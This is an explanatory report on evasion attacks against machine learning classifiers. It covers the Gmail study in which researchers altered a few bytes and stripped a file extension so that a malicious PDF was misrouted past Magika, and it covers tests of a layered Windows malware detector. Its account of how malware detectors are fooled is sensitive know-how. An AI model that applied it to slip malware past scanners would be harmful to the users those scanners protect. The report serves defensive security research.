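# Evasion attacks on machine learning components and the limits of non-AI mitigations

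## How evasion attacks work and where models sit in larger systems

In an evasion attack, an attacker deliberately changes the input to a trained machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker might change some words of an email, the pixels of a photograph or unused bytes in a program file, but does not alter the model or its training data. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Early examples, from 2004, targeted the simple statistical classifiers in spam filters. Researchers later found adversarial examples for image, speech, video and text models, and for detectors of malware and malicious network traffic.

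Most of this research measures how often the model errs. In practice, the model is usually one component of a larger system, meaning a part with its own input and output, alongside ordinary software, fixed rules, networks and people. A face matcher may be part of a login system, for example, and a sign reader part of a car. The people who run such systems used access limits, digital signatures, sandboxes, logs, human review and other security controls long before they used machine learning. Whether those controls also protect against evasion attacks matters in practice because the alternative, making the model itself resist them, is expensive and so far only partly effective.

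### The definition

The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency. It sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, after training has ended. Its goal is an integrity violation, which means the model makes a prediction that serves the attacker instead of the correct one. Poisoning tampers with training, and prompt injection, which slips instructions into the text that a language model reads, has its own entry. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticizes the taxonomy for listing the same attack several times. Model poisoning, for instance, appears under three identifiers. Evasion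 mostly avoids this problem, with one general entry and one for black-box attacks.

As a formula: let f be the model, x the original input and y its correct label. The attacker looks for an input x' such that

‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and ε is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. If the measure is the largest change to any single feature, the attacker may alter every pixel of an image a little. If it is the sum of all the changes, the attack tends to alter a few pixels a lot. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label t replaces the second condition with f(x') = t.

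An evasion attack has to change the model's output while the label y stays true. For images, the budget is largely what enforces this. Without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, and the model's new answer would be correct. A small ε is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person would still see a stop sign.

This reason does not apply to malware, because nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. The label "malicious" stays correct as long as the program still does its damage, and the attacker can add a great deal of inert material without changing what the program does. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the condition more generally as x' ∈ Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the set of changes that the application allows. For a program, this might include inserting instructions that never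 run. However, most arbitrary changes to a program break it. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods developed for images, when applied to network traffic or phishing data without adjustment, produce examples that could not exist as real traffic or pages.

This line of research began in 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to find adversarial examples by following a model's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). The detectors counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so the researchers only allowed the counts to increase and measured the size of an attack by the number of keywords added. They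 tuned each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, then missed nearly every malicious file after five to ten additions.

### Why small changes suffice

The clearest explanation is a piece of arithmetic from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Adding a change η to the input therefore moves the score by w·η, where w is the list of weights. Suppose no single feature may move by more than ε. The attacker's best choice is to raise every feature that has a positive weight by ε and lower every feature that has a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then push the same way, and the score moves by

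ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of features.

In a linear model with 1,000 features and weights of size 0.01, an attacker can shift each feature by 0.1 in the direction that makes the input look less malicious. Each shift moves the score by only 0.001, but together they move it by 1.0, enough to take an input from 0.8 on the "malicious" side of the threshold to 0.2 on the other side. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000), because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A model can therefore withstand ordinary blur and static but still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each shift. Inputs with many features are especially exposed because the total effect grows in proportion to the number of features, even when the limit on each shift stays the same.

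Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable to people, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network has no single list of weights, but its gradient at any given input can be used the same way. One step along the signs of the gradient made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also show an example for a photograph classifier in which the shift equals the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

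Researchers dispute how far linearity explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues give another possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label well in the data but do not match human perception. The attacks work on deep networks whatever the cause, and for linear models the sum above is exact.

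### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute the gradient directly. Few real attackers have this knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also classify adaptive attackers, who know the defence as well and adjust to it, as white-box. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, or how the system turns a file into numbers for the model. A black-box attacker has access only to inputs and outputs.

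Papers use terms such as "black-box" differently, which makes their attack success rates hard to compare. In the NIST scheme by Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker can usually send inputs to the target and see its outputs. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot query the target but knows which features it uses. Biggio and colleagues' "limited knowledge" attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, which would count as grey-box in the NIST scheme.

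In a query attack, the attacker works directly on the deployed model, sending it many slightly different inputs and learning from the answers. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can calculate the slope between two nearby inputs and use enough such pairs to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary between two labels and look for the point on it nearest to the original input. Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), estimates thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. The number depends on the model, how much its answers reveal, and how large a change to the input the attacker can accept.

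A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model, such as a similar product from another supplier, a model trained at home or a stolen copy, and then uses it on the target. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and the attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. They labelled those files by querying the target, but the queries weren't necessary. They report in a footnote that the true labels gave similar results, because the target had classified almost all of the files correctly.

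The same experiment shows that a low success rate can reflect a weak search method rather than a robust model. Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than support vector machines. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped early. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often.

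### Why attacks transfer

It is odd, on the face of it, that an input tailored to one model should fool another with different parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because they are all approximating the same best linear classifier. A short calculation shows what this buys the attacker. Write g for the target's gradient at the input, meaning the direction in which the target's error grows fastest, and let θ be the angle between g and the substitute's gradient. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's error measure grows by roughly

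ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ.

Two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify appear here. One is the length of g, which measures how sensitive the target is to any change. The other is the alignment of the two models. The attack has its full effect at an angle of zero and no effect at a right angle. The third factor is the shape of the substitute's error surface. If it is jagged, the search settles on a quirk of that model, and the resulting attack fails on other models. Simpler models have smoother surfaces and so tend to make better substitutes, which means attackers do not necessarily need a model as large as the target. The team confirmed the pattern on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces.

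Attacks lose strength when they transfer from a substitute model to the target, and attackers compensate by making larger changes than the substitute alone would require. An example that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the target's, so Demontis and colleagues maximise the substitute's confidence in its error, within a limit on the size of the change. Larger changes are easier to notice in images, but in malware they often have little downside for the attacker, so a defence that depends on imperfect transfer is weaker there.

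### Four roles for a model in a system

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that a deployed model is a software component connected to sensors, data storage and other parts, and that errors in it can cascade into whatever depends on it. How they cascade varies with the model's role, such as gate, router, sensor or authenticator.

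Some models, such as spam filters, malware detectors and phishing detectors, act as gates that decide whether something may pass. When a gate misses a bad item, that one item gets through, and the damage depends on what is behind the gate. The component success rate is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. The end-to-end success rate is the share in which the attack achieves its aim against the whole system. If the model errs in 90% of attempts and later checks catch 95% of what it lets through, the end-to-end rate is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. That figure holds only if the later checks catch adversarial examples as often as ordinary bad items, and a change that fools the model may fool them too.

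The later check can also be a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. The sample contains only pages the model was unsure about, so it excludes any adversarial pages that the model confidently accepted as legitimate.

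A router decides which other component handles an input, as Gmail's file-type classifier does when it helps to choose a scanner for an attachment. A router can let a malicious file through without declaring it harmless, by sending it to a check that looks for the wrong things. The file then never reaches the specialised scanner, which can't catch it even if that scanner is flawless. In the arithmetic above, a router's error lowers the 95% itself.

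A sensor turns the physical world into data for other software. A sign reader in a car reports a speed limit, and the planning software uses that limit as if it were correct. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which black and white stickers on road signs misled a classifier. But a sensor usually produces many readings. The camera takes many images as the car approaches, at changing distances, angles and light levels, and the altered sign has to keep misleading the classifier across them.

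An authenticator decides who someone is. An attacker who fools it gets another person's rights, and the rest of the system then treats the attacker as a legitimate user, with no obvious reason to check again. ID.me, a US identity service that state agencies used for unemployment claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. The count includes only attempts the service noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. At least one person got through, according to federal prosecutors, who said a man in New Jersey used wigs to help verify fake driving licences with ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

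### How evasion differs from a software flaw

Security teams know how to fix an ordinary software vulnerability. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a badly written program executes it instead of storing it as text. To fix this, a programmer finds the code that failed to separate input from commands, corrects it and ships a patch.

In an evasion attack, the attacker uses a channel that exists for input, such as an upload form, a mailbox or a camera, and breaks no access rule. OWASP notes that the inputs are valid in both form and meaning, so the usual validation has nothing to reject. It adds that looking for abnormal inputs often fails too, because the attacker designs adversarial examples to resemble normal ones. The code runs as written, so there is no faulty line to fix. The error is spread across all the weights that training produced,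 and correcting the model's answer for one adversarial example leaves an unknown number of similar ones that still fool the model.

Retraining reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method known as adversarial training, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the network against the same simple attack they had used in training, and it was still highly confident in most of its remaining mistakes.

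Smith and Ingram argue, however, that a practical attacker would often not use the gradient methods of the academic literature, and that conventional attacks on the AI part of a system, such as tampering with a model file or a software library, are frequently easier. This is a good argument for spending on ordinary security first, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the attacker already has access to the network or the machine. Someone outside can send an altered attachment without that access, and the phishing pages and the wigs show that evasion need not involve gradients.

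### Two kinds of mitigation

AI-specific mitigations change the model, its training or the processing of its inputs to make evasion harder. Vassilev and colleagues name three that have held up. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs and requires a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and uses the most common answer. For some inputs, it can guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter that answer. Formal verification proves properties of the network mathematically but scales poorly. Many other proposals have failed, including 13 that one group of researchers broke by tailoring an attack to each.

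Non-AI mitigations leave the model unchanged. They include access limits, secrecy about the model, query monitoring, signatures, sandboxes, network rules and human checks. OWASP similarly separates security controls from controls for AI engineers. It classes hiding confidence scores as a control for AI engineers, although this also leaves the model unchanged and works like any other restriction on output.

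These controls act at different stages of an attack. OWASP describes evasion as a search for a working input followed by its use. Rate limits, hidden scores and secrecy obstruct the search, but in a transfer attack the attacker searches on their own computer, so OWASP excludes rate limits and hidden scores from its list of controls against transfer attacks. Signatures and access rules can stop the finished input from entering the system. Sandboxes, network rules and human checks act after the model has erred, so they could work even if the model fails every time. To find out which non-AI mitigations change the outcome of an evasion attack on a given system, one has to compare the end-to-end success rate with and without each mitigation, against an attacker who knows it is there.

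## How Gmail's file-type classifier was made to misroute malware

Gmail checks attachments for malware, partly by using a neural network called Magika to identify their file types. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika by changing a few bytes of a file, and used this to send a malicious PDF through Gmail. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, some of them had helped build Magika, and the Gmail team had agreed to the test. They measured the attack on Magika with more than a thousand files, but demonstrated it on Gmail as a whole with only one.

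### Why Gmail identifies file types first

A scanner that specialises in one kind of file, such as PDFs or Office documents, can catch malware that a general check misses. But it is slow, and Gmail handles too many attachments to run every specialised scanner on each one. Nasr and colleagues describe a three-phase pipeline. A fast check first compares the file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If none match, one or more classifiers identify the file's type. The system then sends the file to a scanner for that type.

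Gmail can't trust a file's name to identify its type, because the sender chooses the name. Older identification tools apply hand-written rules to the file's contents, and a single extra space can be enough to make them fail. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small neural network for the task. It takes up about 1 megabyte and needs about 6 milliseconds per file on one processor. To stay that fast on large files, it reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. It then calculates a probability for each of 113 file types. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "unknown".

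The developers tested Magika on 1.2 million files and report an average F1 score of 99%. (F1 penalizes both missing files of a type and wrongly assigning other files to it.) The best older tool reached 88% on the types it supported. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that in Gmail, Magika sends Office malware scanners several million files a day that would not have reached them if Gmail had relied on the older tools or file extensions. Gmail also uses Magika to enforce its ban on certain attachments, such as executable programs, so removing the model would itself weaken security. According to Google's *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024), Magika also routes files for Google Drive and Safe Browsing, for a total of hundreds of billions of files a week.

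An attacker can evade a malware scanner by making Magika send the file to a different one. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, which doesn't check for the tricks that PDF malware uses. Hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner usually takes a lot of skill and work. The attacker can instead make 1,536 bytes resemble another file type, which Nasr and colleagues consider much easier.

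Fratantonio and colleagues, who developed Magika, had warned that attackers might exploit the open-source model with small changes to a file, and that making it resilient would take significant work. In July 2024 the GitHub user lebr0nli (2024) reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with a confidence score of 1.0. A maintainer replied that a newer version of the model already classified this file correctly, but that making Magika completely proof against such attacks was "likely an impossible task". Gmail used the model anyway because it was more accurate on many important file types, and kept its other file-type classifiers alongside it.

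### Fooling Magika

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail ran the same version at the time. The researchers confirmed the match by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's. The attack was therefore white-box, and anyone who downloaded Magika would have had the same access.

The attack adapts a method that other researchers developed to find text that makes language models misbehave. It uses Magika's gradient to find the bytes with the most influence on the label, tries other values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. Nasr and colleagues ran it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types. They first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes.

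Magika is fast because it reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even when the file is several megabytes. The rest of the file has no effect on the label, so the attacker can ignore it. Changing five bytes alters about 0.3% of what Magika reads, a proportion similar to that in many attacks on image classifiers.

Many of these altered files would be useless to an attacker, because a PDF, for instance, only works if the recipient's computer recognises it as a PDF and the PDF reader finds a valid structure inside it. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript) and changed only bytes that do not affect how the file works, such as those in comments. With up to 13 changed bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases in all seven formats. With no limit on the number of changes, they succeeded every time.

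Real attackers have no particular reason to change only 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues estimate that most common formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning of the file. They count bytes mainly to compare defences and to show how fragile the model is.

The 90% figure measures success against Magika alone and is fairly generous. The researchers used the same files in all their experiments, ten per type, so the seven formats amount to only about 70 files. Most were probably not malware, since Magika's developers had removed any file from the malware-sharing service VirusTotal that an antivirus engine flagged. This probably matters little for the attack on Magika, which depends on the file's type, but it means the 90% is not the share of malicious files that escaped detection.

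Any wrong label also counts as a success, even one that might not help the attacker. For example, a Word document that Magika labels as an Excel spreadsheet could still reach a scanner for Office files. Nasr and colleagues mention the 90% figure in the same sentence of their abstract as sending malware over Gmail, so readers could easily mistake it for the rate at which malware gets through.

### Getting one PDF through Gmail

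To test the whole system, the researchers first had to get a file as far as Magika. They observed that Gmail also applies simple rules based on file extensions. It refused a file ending in ".exe" as soon as they tried to attach it, and it appeared to send a file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified its contents. Fooling Magika therefore did not keep a malicious PDF away from that scanner if the file kept its ".pdf" extension.

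The researchers got around these rules by removing the extension. To get past the signature check, they picked a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect. They altered it to fool traditional file-type tools, then changed more bytes so that Magika no longer identified it as a PDF. Gmail delivered the file to a second account the researchers controlled, and it opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22.

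This proves that the attack could work on the real system, but not how often. A rough formula for the end-to-end success rate would be

s × t × m × w × o,

where s is the share of malicious files that pass the signature check, t the share of those that get past the extension rules and the older file-type tools, m the share that Magika then misclassifies, w the share that the wrong scanner lets through, and o the share that the recipient manages to open. Nasr and colleagues measured only m, and on files that had not gone through the earlier steps. If m were 90% and each of the other four shares were 80%, the end-to-end rate would be about 37%. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because nobody has published the other four.

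It is also hard to tell how much of this one success came from fooling Magika. The researchers say that the correct scanner would have detected the PDF without their changes. However, they chose a file that popular antivirus products had missed, and their description of the test does not include a run in which Gmail blocked the unaltered PDF, also sent without an extension. Such a run would have shown more directly that the misrouting let the PDF through.

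The extension rule is a non-AI mitigation that makes the attack harder because the recipient's computer often uses the file extension too. An extension is normally poor evidence of what a file contains, since the sender can type anything. But Windows, for example, uses it to choose which program opens a file, so double-clicking a PDF without one does not normally start a PDF reader. The attacker must either keep the extension, which sends the file to the right scanner, or change or remove it, which makes the file harder to open. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could persuade the victim to add the extension back, but that adds another step at which the attack can fail.

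The rules did not stop the attack, but they forced the researchers to use previously undetected malware, give up the file extension and fool several classifiers, and the researchers demonstrated the result with only one file. These limits could reasonably be cited as support for the view that ordinary security is enough. Gmail could perhaps have gone further without changing the model, for example by sending every attachment without an extension to several scanners. Nasr and colleagues did not test this. How well it would work depends on how many legitimate attachments lack an extension and whether Gmail could handle the extra scans.

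### Keeping Gmail's version of the model secret

The researchers then worked with Gmail's engineers on a way to keep Magika public while making Gmail's own version harder to fool. They assumed the attacker knows Magika's design and training code, can collect similar files and train substitute models, but does not have the parameters of Gmail's model. They used the same 1,130 files throughout.

The simplest option is to retrain the same network from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private. Nothing else about the model changes, so this tests the effect of secrecy almost in isolation. An attacker who built adversarial examples on one substitute model and changed ten bytes fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% with direct access to the target's parameters.

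A single substitute is a weak basis for an attack because the search partly exploits quirks of that model. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in another malware detector, where a simple one-step attack transferred better than attacks that refined their changes over many steps, which tended to overfit the substitute. An attacker can reduce this problem by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fool all of them. When Nasr and colleagues did this, the success rate rose each time they added models and approached that of a direct attack on the target.

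A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose that each model's gradient consists of a part that all models for the task share and a random part of its own. Suppose also that the random parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part, which is nearly true of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients of any two models. The average gradient of N substitutes then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

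ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With one substitute, the cosine is ρ. As N grows, the random parts cancel out and the cosine approaches √ρ. If ρ is 0.25, the cosine rises from 0.25 with one substitute to 0.46 with 16, and the limit is 0.5. A change of a given size therefore has nearly twice the effect on the target with 16 substitutes as with one. The attacker doesn't need to learn the private parameters, because the shared part is enough.

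The team next gave the private model a different architecture, for example with a different number of layers, which further lowered the success rate of an attacker who had only the public model. The attacker can respond by training substitute models with many different architectures. This improved the attack again, but Nasr and colleagues say it does not guarantee success against a defender with large computing resources.

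The researchers also tried hiding which parts of the file the model reads. The private model still received 1,536 bytes, but from positions that the attacker did not know, shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. Attacks built on a single substitute model became much less successful, because changing bytes that the private model does not read has no effect. But the number of plausible positions is limited, and two models whose windows overlap still read many of the same bytes. The researchers raised the success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions. An attacker who also sent test files to the target could narrow down the positions and reach that rate with less computing power.

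Adversarial training was the standard AI-specific alternative. The team trained a private model on files with 5, 10 or 15 adversarial byte changes. It resisted attacks up to the size it had trained on, but larger attacks succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on unaltered files also fell, from 99% to 97% with 10-byte training and to below 90% with 15-byte training. If the result holds for the mix of files that Google receives, a drop of two percentage points means 2 billion more wrong labels for every 100 billion files. Some of those errors would send malware to the wrong scanner even without an attack.

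Another method, called similarity unpairing, changes the public model instead. The defender retrains it briefly so that it stays accurate while its gradient points in a different direction from the private model's. In the training objective

L = L_xe + λ × C,

L_xe measures errors in predicting the file type, C measures how similar the two models' gradients are, and λ sets the weight given to that similarity. L therefore penalises the public model both for mistakes and for resembling the private one. Trained to minimise L, the public model lost little accuracy and became a worse substitute for the private one. But the attacker can train other substitutes, and when Nasr and colleagues trained several with the same method, the attack became effective again.

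### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted uses a secret key to partly scramble the file's data before it reaches the network. The system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and applies one round of AES, a widely used cipher, to each block. The usual version, AES-128, has ten rounds, according to the security website PostQuantum. The network never receives the original bytes, even in training.

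One round of AES scrambles the file but leaves enough structure for the network to learn from, whereas full encryption would make the file look like random noise. In a standard round, changing one input byte changes four bytes of the output, and a second round spreads the change to all 16. Identical blocks in the same place produce identical scrambled blocks, so the fixed text at the start of a PDF, for example, still produces a recognisable pattern. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy held up well with one round but dropped significantly with more. It also dropped when they used a mode of AES in which each block depends on the ones before it. The single round adds less than a microsecond per file.

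To attack this version, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The researchers suspect that some of these successes were ordinary classification errors that many random changes would also cause.

A secret key probably holds up better than hidden parameters because it changes what the network learns. A retrained Magika has new parameters, but it still learns from the same bytes. The features that distinguish a PDF from a ZIP file are the same, so two separately trained models tend to be sensitive to similar changes to a file. With secret keys, each network learns the file types in a different scrambled form. The networks still classify ordinary files the same way because they train on the same labels, but there is much less reason to expect this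 for unusual files that were not in the training data, such as adversarial examples.

Under the formula above, if the key reduced ρ from 0.25 to 0.01, the average of 512 substitutes would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the target. Averaging would still remove the random parts, but very little of the shared part would remain. Nasr and colleagues do not report ρ for their models, so this is only an illustration, but it fits their results. The number of keys also helps the defender, because an attacker can cover a few hundred positions with a few thousand substitutes but cannot cover the 2^128 possible keys of AES-128.

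The test was slightly easier for the defended model than the one for hidden positions, in which the attacker had up to 4,096 substitutes instead of 512. More importantly, the 50-byte limit favors the defender, because attackers can often change far more bytes without breaking the file. The researchers found that even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. The 20% is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

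Nasr and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the defence. Someone who obtains both the model and the key can carry out a white-box attack as before. Replacing a leaked key would also mean retraining the network, because it only works with the key it trained on. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train the original Magika on one graphics card. An attacker without the key can still try a query attack with a large number of files. In the researchers' tests, attacking the target directly worked better than transferring examples from substitute models. In Gmail, an attacker could do this by sending files to their own account and checking which ones arrive.

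The researchers claim only that access to the public Magika no longer helps an attacker fool the private one, not that the private model is robust in general. Publishing Magika made the attack easier, but it also let outsiders find errors, as lebr0nli did, and gave other developers a better tool. With the keyed version, Google can keep publishing Magika for these benefits without giving attackers a copy of Gmail's model.

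Nasr and colleagues' broader aim was to stop Magika being the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection. This is sensible when a defender cannot make a model fully robust, since an attacker will usually look for the easiest way in. But it is hard to check whether they succeeded, because they measured how much harder Magika became to fool, but not how much work it takes to evade the specialised scanners or to disguise a file by older methods. One older method is to make a polyglot, a file that is valid as several types at once and so has no single correct label. Polyglots are the only limitation that Google's 2024 *Model card* lists for Magika.

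### Magika since the attack

The researchers deployed the keyed defence in Gmail before they published the paper, and say that none of the attacks they describe still works there. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) introduced the first stable public version, which has a faster engine and recognises more than 200 file types. The announcement does not mention evasion attacks. In its *Magika* project description, Google still says that it uses the tool to route files from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, but does not discuss robustness against attackers. Developers who add the public version to their own malware scanners get a model whose parameters any attacker can download, and they do not get the private key that protects Gmail.

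Later research has mostly used Magika as a standard for accuracy. *MimeLens* (2026), for example, compares Magika with a new classifier on file fragments, which Google did not design Magika to identify. The evidence for the keyed defence still comes from the team that developed it. Nasr and colleagues promised to release the code, so others can train and attack their own keyed models, but testing the version in Gmail would again need Google's permission.

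## A layered Windows malware detector tested as a whole

The Gmail test measured how often one component failed, but not how often an attack got through the whole system. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the whole system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, for which they built their own detector, OBELISK. Antivirus companies say they combine several layers of detection but keep the details secret, and academic researchers mostly test one model at a time. OBELISK follows the layered design the companies describe. Because the researchers controlled every part, they could retrain layers, change the rules for passing files on, and record which layer made each decision.

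### Three layers and two thresholds

OBELISK examines a Windows program in up to three steps, starting with the fastest. The first layer holds 236 signatures and a list of fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files. Within hundredths of a second, it blocks a file that matches a signature or releases one that matches a fingerprint. The second layer is a model that takes a fraction of a second to estimate the probability p that the file is malware from static features, such as its header and the functions it imports. The third layer runs the program in an emulator, which imitates Windows, and a neural network called Nebula analyzes the record of what the program did. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file.

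In the standard version of OBELISK, the second layer can block a file but cannot release it. Almost every legitimate program therefore goes through the emulator, and the average file takes at least four seconds. To speed this up, the researchers allowed the second layer to release files as well. A single number, δ, sets both of its thresholds:

- if p ≤ δ, the system releases the file;
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, the system blocks it;
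- if p lies in between, the third layer decides.

An early exit is a decision made before the last layer. The team tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. At the highest value, the second layer releases any file it scores as at most 3.7% likely to be malware.

The fingerprint list also lets files exit early, but it is hard to abuse because an attacker would need a malicious file with exactly the same fingerprint as a Windows file. The second layer releases files based on a model's estimate, which an evasion attack can lower.

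The researchers built three fast versions with this early exit. OBV1 uses the same models as the standard version. For OBV2, they trained the second layer only on files the first layer left undecided. For OBV3, they also trained the third layer only on files in the second layer's uncertain range, which saves many hours of emulation. They compared 37 systems in total, counting the standard version and each fast version at twelve values of δ.

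### Results without an attack

The training data contained 71,505 malicious and 28,707 legitimate programs. The test data contained 17,495 malicious programs, collected three months after the training malware, and 19,809 legitimate ones. The team tuned each system to block about 1% of legitimate programs. OBV3 with the highest δ then detected about 96% of the malware. It was the fastest version to train and among the fastest to run, so a buyer who tested the systems only on ordinary malware would have good reason to choose it.

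The 96% excludes files that the system could not process, which is a large omission because emulators often fail. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier pipeline from the same group with the same emulator, which failed on 39% of the files in one collection and 45% in another. A working product still has to handle these files. Blocking them would have stopped many legitimate programs, so the team released any file that no layer had flagged, even if the emulator had crashed on it. A crash in the last layer therefore has the same effect as an early exit.

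### Attackers with different knowledge

The OBELISK team modified 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven malware families, without changing what the programs do. They either inserted inert content from legitimate programs or added bytes at the end of the file. The four threat models differ only in what the attacker knows. In one, the attacker knows nothing about the system and builds the attack on a public substitute model. In the other three, the attacker has copied the signatures, the second layer's model, or both, but not the thresholds or the third layer.

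| Threat model | Layers the attacker knows | Attacks that the signatures stop in the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| TM1 | None | About 75% |
| TM2 | Signatures | About 25% |
| TM3 | Static model | About 75% |
| TM4 | Signatures and static model | About 25% |

The percentages in the table cover only what the first layer stops. Ponte and colleagues show the detection rates of the complete systems in charts and give numbers for only a few of the differences. They measure the worst case by trying several attacks on each malicious file and counting the file as missed if any attack gets through. This assumes an attacker who can always pick the best attack for each file, so the detection rates are lower than an attacker with a single method would face.

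On this measure, the standard version was the most robust under almost every threat model and tied with other versions for the lead under TM3. OBV1 and OBV2 came next at intermediate values of δ, and OBV3 was the weakest family. Its best setting lost less than 10% in detection on average compared with the standard version. Attacks that fooled the model they were built on also fooled the complete system more often when the attacker knew more.

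OBV3 with the highest δ performed very well on ordinary malware but badly on the altered files. Its second layer released many of them. Its third layer, trained on 3,373 behaviour reports compared with 67,611 in the standard version, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The early exit made the system fast, but it also allowed an attacker to defeat the whole pipeline by fooling only the second layer.

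OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at δ values of about 0.003 and 0.005, near the middle of the range, so lowering δ did not steadily improve robustness. This is probably because δ controls blocking as well as release. If the second layer gives an altered malicious file a 2% probability of being malware, the system releases the file at a δ of 0.037. At 0.003 it sends the file to the third layer, which is safer. If the probability is 98%, the higher δ is safer because the system blocks the file at once. At the lower δ, the file goes to the third layer, which is less accurate and may release it.

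The two thresholds need not mirror each other. A designer could let the second layer block files at 96% but release them only below 0.01%. Ponte and colleagues did not test such a system. It would probably be slower than their fast versions, since most of the time saved comes from releasing legitimate programs early, but attackers would have to push a malicious file's score lower to get it released early.

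### The arithmetic of layers

Security engineers use the term defence in depth for placing several controls in an attacker's way, so that no single failure is enough. The usual argument for it is a multiplication. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that three layers each miss 10% of malicious files, that their misses are independent, and that a file must get past all three. The system then misses

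0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

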